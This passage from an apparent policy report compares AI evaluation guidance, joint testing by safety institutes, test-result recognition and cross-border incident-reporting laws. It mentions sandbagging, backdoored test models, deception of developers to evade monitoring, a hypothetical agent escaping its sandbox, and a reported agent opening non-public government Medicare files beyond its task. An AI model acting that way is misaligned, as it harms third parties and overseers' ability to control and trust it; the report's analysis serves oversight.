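The Network also does not set a score at which governments should worry. This probably made agreement easier, because a shared threshold for danger would have looked much more like regulation to the US government.

### The EU Code and the American uplift draft

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. The Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result reflects the model and not a bug or a leaked answer, and externally valid if the result also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

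Companies that follow this chapter must also draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and guard against models that deliberately underperform. They must consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and normally have to bring in independent evaluators. They must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, a step the Network could leave out because it does not regulate anyone.

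In the United States, the centre published a draft on uplift, numbered SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" covers the same technologies that existing law calls artificial intelligence, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026).

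In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. If 12 of 60 people complete a task with the model and 6 of 60 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and the model has doubled the success rate. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Such studies are expensive, and they take so long that the developer may have released a stronger model by the time they finish.

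| Document | Type of evaluation | Main demands | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's guidance | Automated tests, mostly of capability | Define the purpose and the construct; grade every model the same way; keep final questions separate; save full logs | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | Choose suitable benchmarks; run them carefully; analyse and report the results | Voluntary |
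| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Any method suited to a systemic risk, including uplift studies | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility; realistic elicitation; normally independent evaluators | Voluntary to sign; signatories use it to show that they meet the AI Act |
| NIST SP 2400-801 (draft) | Studies of how much a model helps people | Proposed practices for measuring uplift, which may change after comments | Voluntary |

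These documents are compatible. An evaluator who follows the Network's guidance would do much to make results reproducible, as the Code requires, although the guidance has no legal status with the AI Office. Other institutes can still influence the American text on uplift, since the US centre is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. Commenting now would be easier than negotiating a separate Network document afterwards.

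### Shared software

The UK institute released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, in 2024. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar one called Moonshot. Both can send questions to a model, handle errors and log the results, and they come with many public benchmarks. The Network recommends such programs because they reduce coding mistakes and make tests easier to repeat.

Inspect divides a test into a dataset, a "solver" that gets answers from the model, and a "scorer" that grades them. This suits the Network's approach to comparisons because two institutes can share the dataset and the scorer while each adapts the solver to the model. In the maths example, sharing the scorer would ensure that both institutes follow the same rule on whether "0.5" and "1/2" both count as correct. A written instruction to use the same scoring criteria leaves that decision to whoever writes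 the code.

Sharing test software can do more to make results comparable than agreeing on written descriptions of tests. An institute can send its partner the test itself, and if their scores differ, the two can compare code and settings line by line. The US government also has little reason to object, because a free testing tool imposes no obligations on American companies.

If institutes share a scorer that contains a bug, they will all get the same wrong result, and their agreement will look like confirmation. For important findings, at least one institute should write its own version of the test. Evaluators also still need written guidance, because software can't control what happens on a provider's servers or determine what should be measured.

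### The formal standards route

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI. National standards organisations propose texts, comment on drafts and vote. A new ISO standard usually takes about three years, and in that time developers release several generations of models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its use of AI, but it includes no method for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

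In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Those standards mainly concern high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, rather than frontier models. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard for such models exists, so the Code may have to stay in use for some time.

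Formal standards are still worth having. Governments and companies know how to write them into contracts, and accreditation bodies know how to check that a laboratory follows them. Standards also reach countries outside the Network, including China, which votes in ISO. NIST has tried to speed up the process by giving standards bodies "zero drafts", early texts to start from. The best candidates for standards are terminology and record-keeping, because they change slowly, while the tests themselves would probably be out of date before the final vote.

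### Criticism of the guidance

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the structure of the American draft but argues that it concentrates too much on capability and neglects reliability. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 runs. The same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task, and a harmless change of wording could make it fail. Accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

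An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is fairly easy to manage, because its users can keep those tasks for people, but one that fails a random 30% is much harder to trust. The researchers ran every task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas NIST had treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

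The same criticism applies to the Network's guidance, which recommends several trials per question but also presents them mostly as a way to reduce uncertainty. The institutes have partly addressed this. NIST says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and that it expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and the Network may cover more areas later. But evaluators don't need new guidance to report reliability. If they have already run five trials, they can report how much the results varied without running more.

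The Network also arguably follows the Americans too closely. It refers to AI 800-2 about ten times in a short document, and it cites the first public draft, not a version revised after comments. NIST had welcomed how much of the earlier consensus reflected the US centre's work.

The borrowing is defensible because the US centre has had unusually good access to frontier models, and evaluators who can follow both texts at once will produce results that are easier to compare with American ones. The Network also took its three-way division of questions from the UK institute, and several references lead to Singapore's guide for testing AI applications. The choice of topics is a better reason for concern. In February the members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, but the July document contains no advice on how to do that. Japan, Kenya and South Korea have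 good reasons to write that advice themselves.

The guidance is also very general. It doesn't specify a temperature, number of trials or prompt, so two evaluators could follow every step and still produce scores that can't be compared. The Network leaves these choices open because they depend on the purpose of the test, and fixed settings would soon be out of date. That is a fair reason not to require everyone to use the same settings, but the Network could still publish one fully specified example.

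The example could consist of an open-weight model, a public benchmark, the Inspect code, every setting, and the range of scores that a correct run should produce. An institute whose score fell outside that range would know that something was wrong with its set-up before it tested an unreleased model. Laboratories in other fields already check their instruments against materials of known composition, such as the peanut butter that NIST sells.

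## Joint tests and the acceptance of foreign results

The Network's members have published three joint tests, which they ran mainly to improve their methods and work towards common best practices. They used mostly public test questions and open-weight models, so readers can learn little from the scores about the most dangerous abilities of the strongest models. The last test came out in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later rounds by October 2026.

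| Test | Members | Models | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, academic questions in 14 languages | Software compares answers with a key |
| Languages, February 2025 | Nine, led by Singapore and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, in up to ten languages | One model as judge, then people |
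| Cyberattacks, February 2025 | Led by the UK | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean; 13,000 French-built prompts; ten attempts each | Automated scoring, then people read the logs |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Nine, led by Singapore | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Two models as judges, and people |
| Agents: cyberattacks, July 2025 | UK, Australia and the AI Office ran the tests | Two open-weight models, unnamed | 119 hacking puzzles, ten attempts each | Whether the agent found a hidden text |

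The United States helped to analyse the cyber results in February 2025 but took no part in the July round.

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, all three institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same school maths problems, along with eight worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software picked out the final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

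On the reading test, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States', on a scale that gives partial credit. This gap had a different cause. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. None of these scores is wrong, but a government that received only the British score would rate the model lower than one that received only the American score.

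The US institute ran the academic questions alone. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The reasoning examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Translators and graders

For the language test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but doesn't reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually weaker in other languages than in English, by up to 10 or 15 points. They failed most often against jailbreaks, and at least one model handled only about half of these safely in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse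 in English than in several other languages.

Some of these differences may come from the translations. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin, and a native speaker had to rewrite much of it. Two institutes can also translate a question correctly and still test slightly different things. Some prompts, for example, mentioned Japanese media figures, whom a reader of Telugu might not recognise.

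The automatic judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. These error rates are as large as the differences between languages that the institutes wanted to measure. The judge often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt was a question about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

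Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had only a few graders.

Agents were harder to grade. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in the fraud and leaks test, the two judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were too strict. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

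The agents themselves performed poorly. The closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and the open model 23%. But the pass rate reflected competence as well as safety, since an agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use its tools, or pass a test because it wasn't able to carry out an attacker's hidden instructions.

The Canadian team, for example, found that the open model's rate of leaking sensitive information was 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the model was worse at carrying out Farsi instructions, including malicious ones, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. An institute that received only the pass rate would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

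The write-ups also report different pass rates for the closed model in English, 57% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French one. The two teams may have treated unclassifiable answers differently.

### Settings, tools and faults

The British, Australian and EU teams used the July cyber test to find out which settings affect an agent's score. The two models they tested solved more than half of the puzzles in an easier set of 79, but only about 10% and 8% of those in a harder set of 40.

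As the teams raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's score on the easier set fell by 39%. Model F's score barely changed, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing summary, so a tester who reads only the summary will draw the wrong conclusion about each.

The teams also removed tools. Without direct access to Python, a model could still run it from the command line, so success rates fell only slightly. But the models used far more text, about 13 times as much for Model E on the easier set and 120 times for Model F. An institute with a tight limit on text could therefore get a much lower score than one with a generous limit. In this test, though, doubling an already generous limit helped very little.

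Errors by the testers caused some failures. The instructions for one puzzle said to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. A keyword search of the easier set found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The agents could sometimes work around these faults, so the faults do not explain every failure, but they probably lowered the scores.

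In the language and fraud tests, Singapore ran the models and the other institutes mostly graded the outputs. These tests therefore show more about whether graders agree than about whether two institutes would get the same result separately. However, Japan and Australia reran part of the language test, and several teams ran models in the pilot and the July cyber test. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, although they caution that the reports may leave out some work.

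### When two scores conflict

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes each test a model on 200 questions, drawing different questions from one large pool. The model scores 60% in Ottawa and 68% in Tokyo. Either institute may have drawn an easier set, so the margin on the difference has to allow for luck in both:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 200) ≈ 0.094

The 8-point difference is within the 95% margin of 9.4 percentage points, so the results do not conflict. They don't prove that the institutes agree either, since the data are also compatible with a real difference of 17 points.

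If the scores stayed the same, the difference would just exceed the margin of error with 275 questions per institute. Institutes planning a test should use more, because they can't know their scores in advance. Each would need about 560 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 8-point difference.

They could learn more from 200 questions by using the same ones. Suppose the scores are again 60% and 68%, and the answers compare like this:

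| | Right in Tokyo | Wrong in Tokyo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in Ottawa** | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| **Wrong in Ottawa** | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| **Total** | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The institutes got the same result on 164 questions, so the whole difference comes from the other 36. If neither set-up had an advantage, those 36 should split about evenly. Here 26 favour Tokyo and 10 favour Ottawa, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The margin for this paired comparison is:

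1.96 × √(10 + 26 − 16² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.058

The difference is now larger than the margin of 5.8 points, so the results conflict. An evaluator who applied the first formula to the shared questions would again get a margin of 9.4 points and miss the conflict. Pairing narrows the margin because a hard question tends to be hard at both institutes. It also gives the institutes 36 pairs of transcripts to read, and the pilot teams found their errors by reading such pairs.

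Some of the 36 may reflect only randomness in the model's answers. Each institute should also run the test twice to see how often its own results change.

The closed model's pass rates in the joint tests correspond to 89 of 156 tasks in English and 74 in Farsi, a difference of 9.6 percentage points. If the two sets of tasks had been unrelated, the margin of error on that difference would have been 11 points. Because the tasks were translations of each other, a paired comparison might give a clear answer, but it requires the result for each task, not just the two percentages.

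Ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles produce 400 results, but treating them as answers to 400 separate questions would make the margin of error too small. The UK institute's statistical model avoids this by grouping the attempts by puzzle.

Institutes also have to state what their margins of error mean. In the pilot, the UK reported a maths score of 94.8 ± 0.6 and the United States reported 96.4 ± 0.5, but neither explained the "±". The margins match standard errors for a test of that size, and a 95% margin would be about twice as wide. A reader who took them for 95% margins would see a clear conflict between the scores, when the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

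Institutes that want to recognize each other's results should agree before a joint test on the largest difference they can tolerate, then use enough questions to rule out anything larger. Finding no conflict isn't enough, because a very small test would rarely find one. If they choose five percentage points and their results differ on 10% of shared questions, they need about 150 questions just to bring the margin of error down to five points. If they used different questions, they would need about 700 each.

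### How medicines inspectors accept each other's work

The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. They signed an agreement in 1998, but its section on medicines had little effect until they revised it in 2017. Each side then examined the other's laws, inspection reports and training, and American officials observed audits of European inspectorates. By July 2019 the United States had accepted the inspectorates of all the EU's member states for human medicines.

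An American regulator can now usually rely on a French report about a medicine factory in Lyon instead of sending its own inspectors. It can still inspect the factory if it has doubts, and it decides for itself whether to approve the medicine.

AI institutes could accept each other's test results while leaving decisions about risk to each country. Canada, for example, could accept a British finding about what a model can do and still reach its own decision about the risk. This arrangement should suit US policy better than most foreign demands, because one test that ten governments accept is less work for an American company than ten separate tests.

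A result would need four things to be acceptable abroad:

- **A published protocol.** The tester publishes what the Network's guidance already tells it to record, along with the questions or how it chose them. The public repository of results promised in the Paris Call could hold these records.
- **Access to the logs.** The receiving institute has to be able to look for errors like those in the pilot. If the logs contain details of weapons or jailbreaks, it needs a secure way to read them.
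- **Accreditation of the tester.** Someone independent checks that the tester is competent to run this kind of test, and checks again later.
- **An agreement on equivalence.** The two governments specify which tests they accept, how large a difference they tolerate and when a result expires.

Existing agreements stop well short of mutual acceptance of test results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) provides for joint research, staff exchanges and work towards interoperable evaluation standards. It creates no legal duties, does not authorise sharing classified information, and does not commit either country to accept the other's results. The UK–Canada partnership aims to recognise standards, but institutes can still distrust each other's tests when they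 follow the same standard.

The comparison with medicines is also limited because a developer can change a model or its safeguards every week, while a factory may keep the same production line for years. Mistral's Large 4, for example, changed a lot between its preview and its release. A test result for an AI model should therefore expire when the developer changes the model's weights, safeguards or tools, unless a short repeat test shows that the change made no difference.

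Medicines inspectors have legal powers to enter factories, while most AI institutes need the developer's consent to test a model. Canada, for example, may therefore be unable to check a British result it doubts. Accepting foreign results would help most in countries without access to the model, but these countries are also the least able to notice a bad test, so they have the strongest reason to insist on seeing the test logs.

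### Whether Europe would accept a foreign test

The EU AI Act provides for foreign assessments only of high-risk systems that need an outside assessment, such as some biometric systems. A foreign body can assess those systems if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements. There is no comparable provision for general-purpose models, so the AI Office has no duty to accept tests of them by the British, Canadian or American body.

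The EU's Code of Practice normally calls for outside evaluators. They must have the right expertise, keep their work secure and protect confidential information, but they do not have to be European. A company could therefore submit a report by the UK AI Security Institute as evidence, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give it.

The UK institute has the best chance of having its results accepted. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the Office was one of three members that ran the agent tests on cyberattacks. The UK led that work, so European officials know British methods and software firsthand. Canada is in a weaker position because its institute has no record of running models in the joint tests. It could improve its position by repeating a published British test on an open-weight model.

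The American centre has the best access to models, and the European and British teams have already used its version of the harder hacking test. The obstacle is more likely to be in Washington, because some of the centre's results are classified and, given its mandate, it might not want the AI Office to use the rest against an American company. The company could offer the report itself if the US government allowed it to.

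An auditor approved by a US state would have no automatic status in Europe. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they use outside assessors, but it does not set up a system for approving those assessors. If another state licensed auditors, the licence could help show that an auditor was qualified under the Code. It would not satisfy the separate rules for high-risk systems, which require an agreement between the EU and the auditor's country.

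Companies could avoid part of the problem by hiring one firm that satisfies both sides. If the auditor a company hires under the White House Accord also meets the Code's criteria, it could check the company's controls for the accord and test the model for the AI Office. The two jobs need separate reports, but the firm would have to gain access and learn the company's systems only once.

### Who would accredit the testers

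In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a US clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees, some of which would help new auditing firms start. The government would oversee the clearinghouse, and private auditors would do the testing.

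Assigning auditors is the best part of the proposal. A company that picks its own auditor can avoid one with a reputation for finding problems, and the auditor knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The accord leaves this incentive in place.

The opt-in fee is a weakness, because the companies that most need an audit could stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence, but a clearinghouse under government oversight could be vulnerable too. The clearinghouse would be more useful abroad if it accepted foreign auditors and published the evidence behind each accreditation, so that the AI Office or AISI could make its own judgement.

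Accreditation should cover a tester's working conditions as well as its skills. Adan and colleagues discuss AEF-1, a standard for checking whether outside testers have enough access, computing power and time, and whether they control their methods and conclusions. They add that a tester must be able to continue its work when the next model comes out. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing or model access never had more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

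One recommendation is that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of it. This would give the Canadian and Kenyan institutes a record that other governments could examine. The need is clearest for Kenya. Its staff wrote ten fraud tasks for the July test, but Singapore ran them, and the automatic judges were especially unreliable in Kiswahili.

The Network could also check its members' skills directly. Accredited laboratories often have to take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and compares the results. For AI, the organiser could train an open-weight model to hide an ability, such as solving a certain kind of hacking puzzle only after a particular phrase. Each institute would examine the model without knowing what was hidden. Because the organiser would know the right answer, which the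 institutes never have with a real frontier model, it could tell a good test from a bad one even if most institutes made the same mistake.

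## Reporting incidents across borders

Incident reports are the main way governments learn about failures that tests miss. The EU and California already require some developers to file them, and New York will from January 2027. Each requires the reports to go to its own officials, so the country where the damage happened may not be told.

### What a reporting system has to settle

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count an event as an incident if it harmed or could have harmed people, property or the environment. They treat the policy goal as one of seven parts of a system's design, and it affects most of the others. For example, a report meant to help a victim should be short and arrive within hours, while one meant to help other developers avoid the same mistake can take weeks but has to explain the causes. A government that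 wants to punish negligence needs evidence that a company would be reluctant to record.

The reporting system also has to define which events count as incidents. Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment, reaches the control system of a water company, and stops only because the connection fails. Nobody is harmed, so this is a near miss. It is also a loss of control, and the water company would call it a security breach. A law that requires reports only when harm occurs would not cover this event.

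The developer has the logs, the customer sees the effects, and the victim may know only that something went wrong. So it makes sense to give the developer the main duty to report and everyone else a way to do so. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to tell customers, users and others how to report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's online portal, which accepts reports from the public as well as from developers.

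Finally, the law must set when the reporting deadline starts. If it runs from the incident, a company can break the law before it knows that anything happened. The existing laws mostly count from discovery instead, which means that a company that rarely checks its logs has less to report. This is fair only if companies also have a duty to check for incidents.

### The duties compared

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and requires reports "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps run a power grid.

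California's SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define "critical safety incident" in the same way but set different deadlines for reporting one.

| Duty | What counts | First report | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious disruption of infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breach, death, or other serious harm | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Act is in force; signing the Code is voluntary |
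| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Similar harms from a high-risk system, and legal violations that affect several member states | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread violation, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Authority of the member state where the incident happened | Postponed in practice to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | In force |
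| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| US federal guidance | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits | No binding deadline | CAISSI and the NSA | Voluntary; a legal duty is under consideration |

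The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they apply even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If it doesn't yet have some of the information, it files anyway and notes what is missing.

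The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later. The state laws require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company could meet those requirements without naming the victim, which would leave California with little to pass on if it wanted to warn somebody.

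Article 73 has little effect until the EU starts applying its rules on which systems are high-risk. A law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only Article 73, not Article 55, so a company with both a large model and a high-risk system will have to follow two procedures.

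### How narrow the American definitions are

In both states, theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury. According to the definitions in Counsel Stack, "catastrophic" harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If an agent shut down a port for a week and cost its customers $900 million, the harm would not meet that definition.

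The remaining category, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR notes that deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. This exception is sensible because otherwise the companies that test most thoroughly would have the most incidents to report.

California employees can raise concerns about some problems that their employers don't have to report. The definition for whistleblowers, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage, and it covers general-purpose models below the computing threshold. But evaluation firms get no protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, even though they may be the first to notice a problem.

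New York and California also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the final version brought the act closer to California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline.

A foreign developer could have to report incidents even if its revenue is below the $500 million threshold for large companies. The duty covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large companies.

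California and New York keep the incident reports confidential. California can share them with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed. New York can share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The phrase is not limited to American entities, so an allied government could request the reports. Both states will publish anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but these will be too late and too vague to serve as warnings.

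### Canada, Asia and the federal bill

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required those responsible for high-impact systems to notify a minister of material harm, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada does not appear to have replaced it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Unlike the EU's and New York's rules, it sets no deadline for reporting incidents. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on government inquiries and advice, and companies are expected to cooperate.

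In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force is considering a reporting duty. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte in the US House, uses the same four kinds of incident as the states but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. The water company example would probably count under this definition.

The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports. Congress could offer allied governments a similar option, limited to incidents that affect their countries. This option would fit US policy better than a foreign reporting law, because companies would still report only to the US government.

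### The OECD's common form

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria in eight groups, including the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data and the model. Seven criteria are mandatory and cover basic facts such as what happened and when. The others are optional, so a hospital that knows nothing about a model's training can still complete a report.

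The framework standardises only the content of reports. It doesn't set a deadline, name a recipient or oblige anyone to report. No EU or state reporting duty uses it as the official form. The EU comes closest to adopting it, because the European Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to align with it "wherever possible".

The OECD runs two other projects that are easy to confuse with the framework. Its incident monitor uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards. The monitor is useful for spotting trends, but it could not have picked up the break-in at Australia's health statistics portal until journalists wrote about it.

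The Hiroshima Process reports come from the G7's code of conduct for developers. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD has published the answers since April 2025. A company can use its report to explain its procedure for handling incidents, but the report is not a notice that an incident has occurred.

### A Canadian model and an Australian utility

Suppose a Canadian firm sells a model in Europe and has signed the Code. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American ones. A French engineering company runs the model on servers in New York as an agent that adjusts pumps for a water utility in Australia.

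In March 2027, the agent wrecks several pumps and a town loses its water supply for a week. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to A$20 million. The French company traces the fault to the agent and tells the Canadian firm on 4 March.

| Government | Who must tell it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Canadian firm, under the Code | 6 March if the disruption was serious and irreversible; otherwise 19 March, for serious damage to property |
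| France | No separate duty under Article 73 yet | None |
| Australia | The utility, if this counts as a significant cyber incident under Australian infrastructure law | 12 hours after the utility becomes aware |
| California and New York | Nobody: the model is too small, and nobody was hurt | None |
| US federal government | Nobody, though the firm may report voluntarily | None |
| Canada | Apparently nobody | None |

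The Canadian government may therefore learn nothing about an accident caused by a Canadian model. The American authorities may not hear about it either, although the model ran in New York. The Australian government learns from the utility that the pumps failed, but the developer has no duty to explain the model's part in the failure. Regulators in Brussels receive the fullest account, although the accident caused no damage there.

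The Canadian firm could dispute that it had to file even that report. The disruption may not have been "irreversible", since the town got its water back, and the firm could argue that the AI Act is not meant to protect water pumps in Australia. But the Code's reporting rules do not limit incidents to Europe, and a cautious company would file by 6 March.

Article 73 would not help much after December 2027. The French company might by then be the provider of a high-risk system, but it would have to report to the authority of the EU member state where the incident happened, and Australia is not a member state.

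If the firm had instead used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the agent had escaped its operator's control and killed a worker, the firm would have to report to New York within 72 hours, by 7 March. If further deaths were imminent, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a public safety agency "with jurisdiction". For a town in Australia, that would most naturally be an Australian agency. This emergency rule, which California shares, is the only part of either state's law that might lead a firm to warn the country in danger directly.

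The utility could solve much of the problem by contract. It could require the French company to pass on any incident report about the agent within a day, and the French company could require the same of the developer. This needs no treaty or new law, but it protects only customers. It would not have helped Australia's health statistics portal, whose operator had no contract covering the test that led to the breach.

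### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November 2026.

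| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
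| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian institute learn of it | 92 |

The government's figure of 84 days, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates use the same country's time.

For about 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident. It found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the remaining 29 days. To speed up discovery, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run, or at least check the logs soon afterwards.

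OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That would justify an incomplete first report, but it is a poor reason to send none, because the agency could have started checking its own logs in August. Altman acknowledged to Prime Minister Albanese that the company's protocols had not been good enough.

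On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, together with reports on six other incidents. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. A victim's need to repair its systems is a good reason both to delay publication and to tell the victim quickly.

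Services Australia also lost time, as nine days passed between the email and the first message to the country's AI Safety Institute. A ministerial adviser suggested briefing the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had rated the incident as low impact, which was reasonable for the data involved but did not reflect the significance of an AI agent breaking into a government system on its own.

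### Whether any law would have forced earlier notice

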